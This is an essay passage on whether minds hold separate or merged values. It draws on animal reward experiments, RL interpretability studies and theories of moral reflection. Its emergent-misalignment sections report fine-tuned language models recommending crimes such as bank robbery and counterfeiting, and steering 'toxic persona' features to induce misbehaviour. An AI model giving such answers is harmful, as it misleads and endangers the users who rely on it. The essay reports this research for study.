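In the experiments so far, the animals had already experienced each reward while they wanted it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens when a need is completely new. Whenever a metal lever slid out of the wall, they squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rats' mouths. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from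 the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 such pairings, the team gave the rats drugs that imitate the brain's signals of salt deficiency, a condition they had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went straight to it and sniffed and gnawed it, although they had only ever learned that it led to something disgusting. They took no more interest than before in the sugar lever, or in a third lever that predicted nothing. Some days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the attraction had partly reversed, even though they hadn't tasted the very salty water in the meantime.

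This is hard to explain if learning leaves each cue with a fixed amount of attraction or aversion, as in the toy calculation for the child's drinks. Rats that learned that way would have stayed away from the salt lever until they had tasted salt in their new condition and liked it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates the lever's appeal each time, from what the animal has learned and the state of its body.

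An observer counting the rats' values who saw them only before the drugs would list an aversion to the lever, and one who saw them only afterwards would list a desire for it. Both would describe the behavior correctly, but a single learned association between the lever and saltiness is enough to explain what each saw. The result may not generalize beyond salt, because the appetite for salt is inborn. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares it with findings that seem to contradict it from research on incentive learning, in which animals often have to try a food in a new bodily state before they change how hard they work for it.

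### Learning separately and adding up

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simple way for a brain to do what the salt-deprived rats did. The animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or water, and adds them up according to what it needs now:

V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x).

Here *x* is the animal's situation, Vᵢ(x) is how much reward of type *i* it has learned to expect from there, and mᵢ is its current need for that type. Each Vᵢ improves through its own prediction error,

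δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x),

where rᵢ(x) is the reward of type *i* it receives, x′ is the situation it ends up in, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected for that type of reward, δᵢ is positive and Vᵢ(x) goes up.

Suppose an animal knows an orchard with plenty of fruit and a stream with a few berries beside it. (The numbers are invented.)

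| Place | Food value | Water value | Total when equally hungry and thirsty (both needs 1) | Total when mainly thirsty (food 0.2, water 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.2 |
| Stream | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

When the animal is equally hungry and thirsty, it goes to the orchard. After a large meal, it goes to the stream instead, without having learned anything new. An animal that had stored only the totals, 7 and 6, would still go to the orchard and would switch only after several disappointing trips. Likewise, if the salt lever's salt value is 5 and the need for salt changes from −1 to +1, the lever's total goes from −5 to +5 overnight.

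The two animals behave identically, though, as long as their needs stay the same. Millidge and colleagues show that whenever needs are constant, their model gives exactly the same values as a standard learner with one kind of reward. So finding out whether an animal keeps separate values for each kind of reward would require changing its needs.

Even then, its behavior wouldn't show what the accounts are. Suppose a second animal stores the sum of the two values for each place (7 for the orchard, 6 for the stream) and the food value minus the water value (5 and −4). It multiplies the sum by half the total of the two needs, and the difference by half the amount by which the food need exceeds the water need. When it's mainly thirsty, these multipliers are 0.6 and −0.4, which gives 2.2 for the orchard and 5.2 for the stream, as before. The two animals' totals agree for any pair of needs. One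 could say that the first animal values food and water, while the second values nourishment in general and leans toward one or the other. An experimenter would have to look at the neurons to tell the animals apart.

Need and learning aren't completely separate either. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish chose a stimulus over an equally palatable alternative substantially more often if they had first encountered it when hungry. To account for such findings, the researchers also scale the prediction error by the current need, so animals learn faster about what they lack. A child who usually had juice when she was thirsty and soda when she wasn't might then value juice more, even if she had enjoyed them equally.

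### One dopamine signal or many?

Neurons in the midbrain release *dopamine*, a chemical messenger. In the standard theory, dopamine carries a single prediction error for reward as a whole, which the rest of the brain uses to determine what to strengthen. That would put every kind of reward on a common scale before any learning. The reward bases model instead predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more strongly to some types of reward than others.

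Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that recorded dopamine neurons while an animal saw cues for different types of reward. It provided data on 19 neurons from one monkey. The monkey chose between various amounts of juice and banana, and its choices showed how much it valued each. Millidge's team reanalysed how each neuron responded to the cues.

The results give some support to both sides. All 19 neurons were more active the more the monkey valued the reward, and at least one seemed to respond to value alone, whether the reward was juice or banana. A common scale would produce this pattern, which the original experimenters had also found in a larger set of neurons using different juices. But in 7 of the 19, the response to value also depended on the type of reward. One of them fired less than usual when the monkey saw the cue for a large piece of banana, its second-favourite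 reward. If every neuron carried the same signal, the neurons that responded most to the best juice should also have responded most to the best banana, but the correlation between the two responses was about zero.

Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of juice and banana, in varying proportions, rather than to just one of them. Millidge and colleagues show in a simulation that a mixed population can still learn the right values for each type of reward, so the food and water accounts could both be accurate without separate neurons for each. They also note that describing the neurons as mixing juice and banana errors is mathematically equivalent to saying they track overall value, adjusted for the type of reward. The choice between the two animals in the previous example therefore remains open in the only brain where anyone could test it. The sample of 19 neurons is also too small to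 say much about monkeys in general.

Dopamine's effects also depend on where in the brain it goes. Sias et al. (2022) studied the dopamine neurons that connect to the basolateral amygdala in rats. Activity in this pathway was necessary and sufficient for a rat to learn which reward a cue predicted, but it didn't make the cue more valuable in general or reinforce behavior. This fits well with the results of Corbit and Balleine's lesion studies, and it's difficult to reconcile with the idea that dopamine is one signal that carries the same information everywhere.

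In the preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) studied how hunger affects dopamine by activating mice's AgRP neurons and measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in motivation. On its own, the activation had little effect on dopamine, but it greatly increased the dopamine response to food and reduced the response to cocaine. The response to unfamiliar chocolate pellets was modest at first and grew once the mice had eaten them, so hunger seems to work partly by amplifying what an animal has already learned.

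Activating the hunger cells about halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine neurons. That should make those neurons readier to respond to anything, so it is unclear why the effect is limited to food. Bacharach and colleagues suggest two explanations. Hunger may act on dopamine neurons that are specific to food, or the same neurons may serve many rewards, with hunger boosting only the food-related signals that reach them. Only the first would be an intrinsic division between kinds of reward at this stage. Their experiment can't distinguish the two, because either would make the mouse keener on food but not on cocaine.

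A single final signal, such as the valence in Byrnes's theory, could still combine all of this further along, but it's unlikely to be dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite, although it did affect how much the animals drank.

### Many bids, one action

An animal has to settle on something to do, however its brain stores values. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* explains how the lamprey, a primitive fish, does this. Separate regions of its pallium, the forerunner of our cerebral cortex, specialize in different behaviors, such as tracking prey, clinging to a rock or fleeing. Each region sends a "bid" to the striatum, and the bid is stronger when the behavior seems more urgent. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, which suppress all the behaviors by default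 and release only the one with the strongest bid.

So graded inputs produce an all-or-nothing output, as in the child's choice between juice and soda. A lamprey flees outright even when its bid for fleeing is only slightly stronger than the competing bid. A reader of Pope and Turner's essay took the resemblance to their account of shards bidding for plans as evidence for shard theory. The resemblance does suggest that brains can work by competitive bidding, but in the lamprey, behaviors compete, and one behavior can serve several values. For example, the child may walk to her grandmother's kitchen for the juice, the warmth and her grandmother's company.

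The hungry and thirsty mice also show that taking the strongest bid can't fully explain how the brain chooses. A mouse that always served its stronger need would have alternated regularly between food and water once the two needs were equal, which is one of the strategies that Richman and colleagues ruled out. A mouse's brain apparently also favours whatever the mouse is already doing and switches partly by chance. An observer who sees a mouse turn from food to water and concludes that its thirst has just overtaken its hunger will therefore often be wrong.

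### From thirst to friendship

Hunger and thirst are easy cases. When the body runs short of water, for example, specific cells detect the shortage. It's hard to imagine what a cell would measure to detect a shortage of honesty. Companionship is a better candidate for a type of reward that the brain tracks separately. Bacharach and colleagues mention evidence that dopamine neurons reinforce behavior that leads to social rewards, as well as food and water. Millidge and colleagues cite insects with dopamine neurons that respond to courtship. They leave the full list of reward types to future research.

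But suppose that company does have its own account. Friendship would still be more like a row than a column in a table like the one for the orchard and the stream. Visiting one friend might score 5 for company and 2 for food, and visiting another might score 3 for each. The columns could have intrinsic boundaries, because inborn circuits keep the rewards apart, even if the rows changed only gradually from one friend to the next. Honesty would also be spread over several columns, since telling the truth sometimes brings approval, sometimes avoids punishment, and sometimes means going without dinner. On this model, the best evidence for separate parts in the brain is about the rewards that values are made from.

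Researchers could test part of this by devaluation. After a long day with her friends, a child should put less effort into arranging more company but work as hard as ever for juice. If she put less effort into seeing those same friends but not into seeing others, her liking for company would have parts. Honesty is hard to test this way because people don't get their fill of telling the truth in an hour. An experimenter could penalize honesty, but a child who then lied might value it as much as before and want something else more.

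## Do trained neural networks hold separate values?

Researchers can do something with an artificial neural network that is almost exactly like raising the same child twice and leaving out one picnic the second time, which no one can do with a real child. They choose the network's rewards, keep copies of it, and can rerun the same situation with one number changed. A network contains two kinds of numbers: *weights*, the adjustable parameters that training sets, and *activations*, the temporary values that the network computes from its input.

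Results about networks are weak evidence about people, though. Networks have no bodily needs, such as thirst. The usual training method also estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, which is far more precise than the thirty-second rule Udell imagined for babies. Language models also learn from human writing, so they could copy a human-looking arrangement of values from descriptions of people. Results about networks can still show which arrangements learning is able to produce.

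### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

A group that Turner supervised ran an early test. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that steers a mouse through random mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right during training. The cheese and the corner therefore went together, like the juice and the grandmother's kitchen in the earlier example.

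When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes towards the empty corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the two. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. At the same walking distance, cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the mouse more. This fits shard theory's picture of influences triggered by particular contexts, though the prediction was wrong for nearly a fifth of the choices.

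About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. The team found 11 channels with high activations wherever the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. When the team raised just one of the 32,768 activations by hand, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, although there was no cheese there. Editing all 11 channels steered the mouse slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other cheese-tracking circuits that the team hadn't found.

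They could also influence the two goals separately. They recorded how the network's activations differed with and without cheese, and subtracting that difference while the network ran made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, and doing both at once had both effects. The reverse edits did little. For example, adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

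The channels mostly contain information about where the cheese is, which is knowledge and not a value in the sense used here, so this is weaker evidence for two values than it looks. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A child who can't see the juice won't reach for it either, however much she likes it. The experiment shows that the network's two pursuits depend on partly separate information, but it shows less about whether the strength of each pursuit has its own mechanism.

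### Agents with more goals

A follow-up used a game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, in nearly the same pattern but at different levels, so this network had no separate channels for each target. With the locks removed, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time.

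So a single control could change the agent's goal, which is hard to reconcile with a separate mechanism for each goal. But the keys are only steps towards the gem, and the agent never had to weigh one against another during training. It may have had one goal with several stages rather than a separate value for each object.

The agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a June 2025 post, had more varied rewards. It played a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, fighting monsters, gathering materials and making tools. The researcher first looked in its activations for explicit goals, such as which item it would gather next, but the activations predicted these no better than the raw view of the game did.

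The researcher learned more from the weights. He trained copies of the agent, each on a single reward, such as one for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. He then moved only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for it to do as well as the retrained copy. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons. When he moved two sets at once, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

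These sets resemble Simon's rooms with thin walls, and unlike in the modular learners, nobody designed the walls. However, the penalty favoured small changes from the start, so the experiment shows that a small change is enough to redirect the agent but leaves open whether those weights already stored each goal. The post suggests that the extra training may just have strengthened simple reflexes, much as one might strengthen a shard.

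### When one bad habit brings others

Teaching a language model one bad habit can change its conduct elsewhere, which suggests that its values aren't neatly separate. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. They took well-behaved models and trained them further on answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions. Two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code presented as educational, didn't have this effect.

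The educational control matters most for drawing boundaries. Both groups of models learned to write flawed code, but the bad behavior spread beyond code only when the request included no acceptable reason for the flaws. A habit of writing bad code therefore can't by itself explain the spread, which seems to have depended on what the flawed code implied about whoever would write it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with other kinds of bad advice. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers, each on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. For health advice, the effect appeared when only a quarter of the training answers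 were wrong, while for code even a mild effect needed three quarters. The same thing happened in a reasoning model that saw no examples of bad answers but was rewarded for giving them.

Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to realign a model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

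### A cast of villains

Wang and colleagues explain the spread by *personas*, characters the model learned to imitate from the text it first trained on. A villain is more likely than an honest adviser to give dangerous car advice, so training on such advice strengthens the villain persona. This also makes the model more likely to give villainous answers on other subjects, such as robbing banks.

To look for these characters, the team used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, simpler network that learns to describe the first network's activations as a sum of a few *features*, each of which is a direction in the space of possible activations:

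x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the network, dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A common version of the training minimises the error in this description plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, which makes most of them zero for any given text.

Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and tested each by *steering*, adding its direction to the activations while the model wrote. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. It was also more active in every misaligned model than in any well-behaved one they compared.

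In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

That is fairly good evidence for a shared cause behind many behaviours, but not for a single trait. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten features concern sarcasm. Their directions are more similar to one another than random directions are, but they still differ, and so do their effects. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without getting more facts wrong, whereas one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in different ways, with those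 trained on subtly wrong answers less likely to recommend crimes than those trained on absurdly wrong ones.

### Does the misbehaviour fade with distance?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that after the bad training, the model's answers tended to be less evil the further a prompt was from the training examples. They measured this distance for 822 prompts, using the activations of the original model before the bad training. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They reject the idea that the model turns into an evil character.

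This looks much like the behaviour of the pigeons that pecked less at colours further from the rewarded one. On this view, the effect of training a network on bad medical advice fades gradually as prompts become less like the training examples, with no sharp boundary. The match is less exact than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged similar prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest.

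They also checked whether the same direction in the activations accounts for misalignment regardless of the training data. Anna Soligo and colleagues had found very similar directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. The table gives the similarity for some wider comparisons, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average similarity |
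|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

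A single trait should have produced high figures in every comparison, but they range from strong to none. They don't show the wide gap that Simon found between chemical bonds, though six comparisons are too few to establish a continuum. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised the medical model's misaligned answers to 15.3%.

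The third row also shows that format matters, since writing the same medical content as code changed the direction a good deal. Across several such rewrites, made both ways, misaligned answers fell by about half. A person's attitude to bad medical advice presumably doesn't depend on whether it is written as a sentence or a Python function, so the similarities that affect a network can be quite unlike those that affect people.

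For their last argument, Li and colleagues compare the trained models with ordinary models that they told to be evil. On average, the evil prompt produced no fading with distance (a correlation of −0.08, against −0.75 after training on insecure code), but the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced about the same fading as the training did, while in Gemma the answers became *more* evil with distance. The contrast therefore holds for three of the four models.

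The two explanations are compatible if the villain features are most active on prompts that resemble the training examples. The best explanation seems to be several overlapping traits whose influence weakens as prompts become less like those examples. This leaves open whether the traits share a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that similar directions in two models don't show that the same components produce them. Even when two behaviours use the same components, those components may function differently in each.

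### No final list of features

Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders don't yield one canonical set of units. Larger autoencoders pick up features that smaller ones miss, and many of those features can be broken down into combinations of others. This is a reason against training an autoencoder on a network, picking out the features that affect its choices, and calling them its values.

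For example, suppose deceit and insult are two directions at right angles, and a villain's speech contains one unit of each. An autoencoder with room for two features describes the speech as deceit plus insult, with a total strength of 2. An autoencoder with room for a third can add a "villain" direction halfway between them and describe the speech with that feature alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Both descriptions are exact, so whether the speech appears to have two traits or one depends on how many features the autoencoder has room for.

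Anyone who lists a person's values faces a similar choice. Schwartz divided the same circle into ten values and later into 19. But most features aren't values, because they represent topics, tones or bits of grammar and don't favour any outcome. Researchers can also test a feature by adding it and watching what changes, which they can't do with a questionnaire item.

The network may still have divisions even though there is no canonical list, because the autoencoder may be a poor tool for finding them. The same doubt applies to the agent with the keys. Autoencoders trained on its layers didn't separate the targets either, and the post takes this as confirmation that the network uses shared channels. If autoencoders can miss natural units, this result is weaker evidence for shared channels than the post suggests.

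### Telling a model to value power

Researchers have also tried to give language models values from Schwartz's circle. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, took each of the ten original values in turn, such as power, told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values it, and then gave them Schwartz's questionnaire and other tests. For every model, the values on the resulting map formed roughly the same circle as in humans. Benevolence and universalism, taken together, also tended to go with the opposite behaviour from achievement and power.

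Each instruction named one value, but the instructions must have moved related values too. If each had raised only the value it named, and the team had used all ten equally often, every pair of values would have a correlation of −1/9 and there would be no circle.

But the models could have learned this from text. Their training text probably included Schwartz's theory, and certainly included descriptions of ambitious politicians and selfless nurses. The instructions also used Schwartz's descriptions of the values. A novelist asked to write as a power-hungry person would give much the same answers without wanting more power. The experiment shows that models can reproduce the associations people make between values, but it gives little evidence about whether the models have values arranged that way.

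*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check and found a weaker result. It instructed three models to embrace or reject each of the ten values, then counted how many related values moved in the direction Schwartz's theory predicts. The targeted value moved as intended, but only about half of the related values moved as predicted (between 0.47 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1). The score would have been 0.5 if each related value had moved up or down at random, although the paper describes this consistency as high.

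Language models can also exaggerate the values they are prompted to imitate. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to imitate thousands of real people based on their online reviews, comments and movements. When they made the models reason more about each person's psychology, the imitations became more extreme and more alike. With four rounds of reasoning, the simulated people's values varied about 41% less than those of the real people.

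A better experiment would change a model's values through training, without naming those values. For example, researchers could reward the model for choices that favour tradition over novelty in cooking, then measure its attitudes to security, authority and kindness. They could repeat this with invented values that appear in no psychology book. If related values still changed together, it would be harder to attribute the pattern to what the model had read.

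## Does reflection merge values or sharpen them?

In the previous sections, values merged or stayed separate mostly because of rewards, punishments and bodily needs. But people also think about what they care about. A woman might decide that she only minded lying because lies hurt people, and her concerns about lying and about hurting people would become one value. Or she might decide that a comforting lie to a dying friend doesn't count as dishonest, which would give her value of honesty a boundary it didn't have before.

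### Which charity?

Pope's example is someone with common-sense values such as "don't steal", "don't kill" and "be nice" who has to choose a charity. Her values don't help much, because no charity asks her to steal and supporting any of them would be nice. She looks for a new value that could settle the question and considers classical utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. By that standard, she should pick the charity that does the most good per dollar.

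Utilitarianism also applies to questions that her existing values already settle, so those values would lose their influence if she adopted it whole. She then looks for situations where utilitarianism conflicts with her existing values, a stage Pope describes as a negotiation. Each time they conflict, she can amend utilitarianism, restrict its scope, or reject it if neither works.

Suppose she asks whether to take $500 from her employer, who would never notice, and donate it. Utilitarianism might approve. She could amend it to say that she should follow the rules that would produce the most happiness if everyone followed them. This is roughly *rule utilitarianism*, one of the refinements Pope mentions. If she then asks whether to miss her brother's wedding to work overtime and donate the wages, she could restrict utilitarianism to money she has already set aside for charity.

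These two repairs have opposite effects on the boundaries between her values. After the amendment, utilitarianism and "don't steal" both forbid the theft, so her behavior gives less reason to treat them as separate values. The restriction gives charitable giving a boundary that reward did not create. That boundary may be quite sharp, because she can state it in words and check which account a dollar is in. Pope's process can therefore merge values or sharpen them, and which it does may depend on which awkward cases she happens to think of.

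Pope instead uses "value reflection" to mean adjusting the trade-offs among values a person already holds. A father who spends every weekend half working and half playing with his son might do better at both by working on Saturdays and keeping Sundays free. The new schedule doesn't merge his values and might even separate them further, since each would now be rewarded on a different day. Formal models treat such trade-offs as bargaining, and their results depend on how one counts the values.

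### Does a mind notice that its values have run out?

Pope expects any system that can learn values to end up doing something like moral philosophy, because values learned in one domain don't extend easily to a very different one. A reader replied that engineers would have to build this in on purpose. By default, the reader argued, a system trained on rewards is uncertain about the facts of a new situation but not about what to value in it. People find moral reasoning as natural as seeing, which hides how much it owes to evolved social instincts for following norms and pushing back against them. An AI without such instincts would have no standard for judging that its values had failed to generalise, so it would act on what looked to us like a bad generalisation.

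Pope asked why evolution would have favoured such a particular style of thinking. He said he meant only the small part of moral reasoning that extends existing values to new circumstances, and that he expected many kinds of system to share its simple core.

The pigeon experiments support one of the reader's points. The birds had a graded response to each new colour, but nothing in that gradient indicates when a colour is too unfamiliar for the response to be reliable. A system that generalised only in this way would never search for a new value. Conflict could prompt a search if two values favoured different actions about equally strongly and left the system stuck. But the system could also choose at random, and neither Pope nor the reader offered evidence about which a learning system would do.

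### From many concerns to one

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process that mostly merges values, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader one. For instance, a man who hates litter on the beach, felled woodland and oil on seabirds may come to think of himself as an environmentalist. The broader value then covers things none of the earlier ones did, such as an invisible gas that damages the ozone layer.

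Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, or preserving a person's existing values and goals. Utilitarianism is his clearest example of systematization, but he thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. He also describes the reverse process, *value concretization*, in which someone who starts out caring about friendship in general comes to care mostly about a few particular friends.

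He thinks the urge to systematize is strongest in morality and weak elsewhere, such as in taste in food. If he's right, the child who likes apple juice and soda may never ask herself whether she really values sweetness. Reflection would then change the boundary between honesty and kindness but leave the one between juice and soda where her rewards had put it.

One of Ngo's moral examples comes from moral foundations theory, which lists five foundations. He says that many Westerners have come to treat one of them, the avoidance of harm, as basic and the other four as ways of serving it. They therefore condemn shocking but harmless acts, such as eating a dead person who had consented, much less often than other people do. A reader added that, according to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, this pattern is most prominent among educated people, whose upbringing taught them to justify moral claims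 by pointing to harm. The pattern could mean that their values have merged, or that they still feel disgust at such acts but have learned which justifications their peers accept.

Merging can also turn something valued for itself into a means. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only useful as a means to happiness, and starts lying whenever it helps. But he doubts that motivations divide cleanly into *intrinsic* ones, for things wanted for themselves, and *instrumental* ones, for things wanted as means. He places goals such as a successful career somewhere in between. If honesty can gradually change from an end to a means, there may be no moment when it stops being a separate value and she goes from having two ultimate values to one.

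### When a means becomes an end

Values can also change in the other direction, when a means becomes an end. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, describes a man who went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea now that he is a wealthy banker and doesn't need the wages. Similarly, a good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. Allport called this *functional autonomy*, meaning that the new motive no longer depends on the one it grew from.

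So one value becomes two without anyone reflecting on it. This is awkward for shard theory, which groups influences by the rewards that produced them. The sailor's love of the sea and his liking for money grew out of the same wages, so shard theory would group them together. Allport calls the remaining bond between two such motives "historical, not functional". If he is right, a person's past is a poor guide to how her motives divide now.

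His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the animal experiments he cites are ambiguous. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often still performed it when they were full. In another experiment, a researcher painted rats' ears with an irritating film, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, their ears had healed but they still cleaned themselves unusually often. But Guttman and Kalish's pigeons also kept pecking long after the food stopped, so the rats may have had habits that hadn't yet faded rather than new values. Flexible behavior would be better evidence of a new value. If the banker buys a boat, moves to the coast and reads shipping forecasts, he wants the sea, because a habit would only make him repeat what he used to do on board.

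The psychologist William McDougall objected that if means could turn into ends, well-practised skills such as walking should become ever stronger motives. Allport replied that a skill motivates people for its own sake only while they are still mastering it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, but an adult walks to get somewhere. On this view, art and science stay interesting because nobody ever perfects them. The reply is ingenious but too strict, and Allport partly admits this in a footnote about people who like going for walks.

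Later psychologists measure how far a means has become an end. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, define an "intrinsicality continuum" by how completely an activity and its goal fuse in a person's mind. Fishbach and Woolley point out in *The structure of intrinsic motivation* that even an employee who happily takes her work home is also working for her salary. This fits Ngo's view that there is no clean break between being motivated to do something as a means and as an end.

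The best-known test is a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, which Fishbach and Woolley review. Children who enjoyed drawing received a "Good Player Award" with a gold star for drawing. Later, when they expected no award, they drew much less than before. If enjoyment and the award had been independent reasons to draw, removing the award should have left the enjoyment intact. Fishbach and Woolley attribute the drop to the award weakening the link between drawing and self-expression. But they also report that repeated rewards can make an activity enjoyable in itself, especially at work, where people expect to be paid. An award could therefore join the two motives or separate them, depending on what the child already thought drawing was for.

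### Turning habits into principles

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis describes in more detail how reflection could do this. He starts with a mind full of learned *heuristics*, each of which recommends an action in response to some part of the world. The mind then develops a general ability to plan. The planner has no direct access to the contents of the heuristics, so it infers what each is for from when it becomes active and how it would respond in imagined situations. The planner then looks for an outcome that several heuristics all help to bring about, and makes that the goal. Ruthenis calls this process *value compilation*.

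In one of his examples, a man grows up rich and likes expensive cars and silk pillows. He later concludes that what he values is high status. He would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, a trade that would have baffled him as a child. Other likings, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma, stay separate because they have no common effect. Reflection can also split a value. Someone whose wish to smoke conflicts with her health might divide that wish into a wish to relax and a wish to feel cool, and satisfy both with a stylish fidget toy.

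The order in which a person compiles values and meets new situations can affect what she does. A woman might like looking at spiders and reading about them, but want to flee when one is near. Suppose each reaction has a strength of 1. In a country with few spiders, she compiles the first two into "I like spiders". Ruthenis supposes that a compiled value is about as strong as its sources together, so this one has a strength of 2. Then she moves to a country full of spiders. Before she compiled anything, only the urge to flee would have applied to a spider on her arm. Now "I like spiders" also applies and outweighs that urge by 2 to 1, so she stays put.

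Ruthenis suggests she might instead settle on "I like spiders, but only from a distance", which would set a limit on her liking. If she had grown up among spiders, she might have compiled all three reactions into something lukewarm. So two people with the same initial reactions can end up with different lists. Whether reflection magnifies small differences also matters for getting a machine to share human values.

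Ruthenis later abandoned part of this account. In a comment on Ngo's essay, he asked why someone who values three things would start to care about a principle that summarises them. He now thinks people translate their values into more abstract terms to save effort, turning "I like Bob and Alice" into "I like people", for instance. Ideally, they would treat the translation as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original values, but they forget to, and their values drift. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone who values honesty may have no settled view on what counts as a lie until she has a principle for deciding.

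The two explanations predict different behavior. Suppose a policy would help people in general but ruin the woman's friends Bob and Alice. If "I like people" is a forgotten shortcut, reminding her how it began should make her side with her friends. If it has replaced a vaguer liking, the reminder should make little difference.

### Boundary or label?

Another reader of Ngo's essay doubted that reflection changes values at all. On this view, a principle that someone writes down describes her values but doesn't change them, and if she follows it where the description is wrong, she will probably feel bad afterwards. Aronowitz (2021), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, makes a related distinction between a person's explicit values and the latent ones in how she divides up the possibilities open to her. The two can differ, but those divisions also reflect things that have little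 to do with values, such as the layout of buildings and which people are present. A mismatch between the two is therefore only weak evidence that she doesn't really hold the value she states.

Ruthenis's original account suggests how a label could grow a shard of its own. In people, learning continues after the reflection. Each time the vain man enjoys the admiration that his yacht brings, the reward strengthens his concern for status, while his old liking for silk pillows gets no reinforcement and may die out. A neural network whose weights no longer change would have to work out the principle again each time. If this is right, a value that someone endorses but never acts on stays a label.

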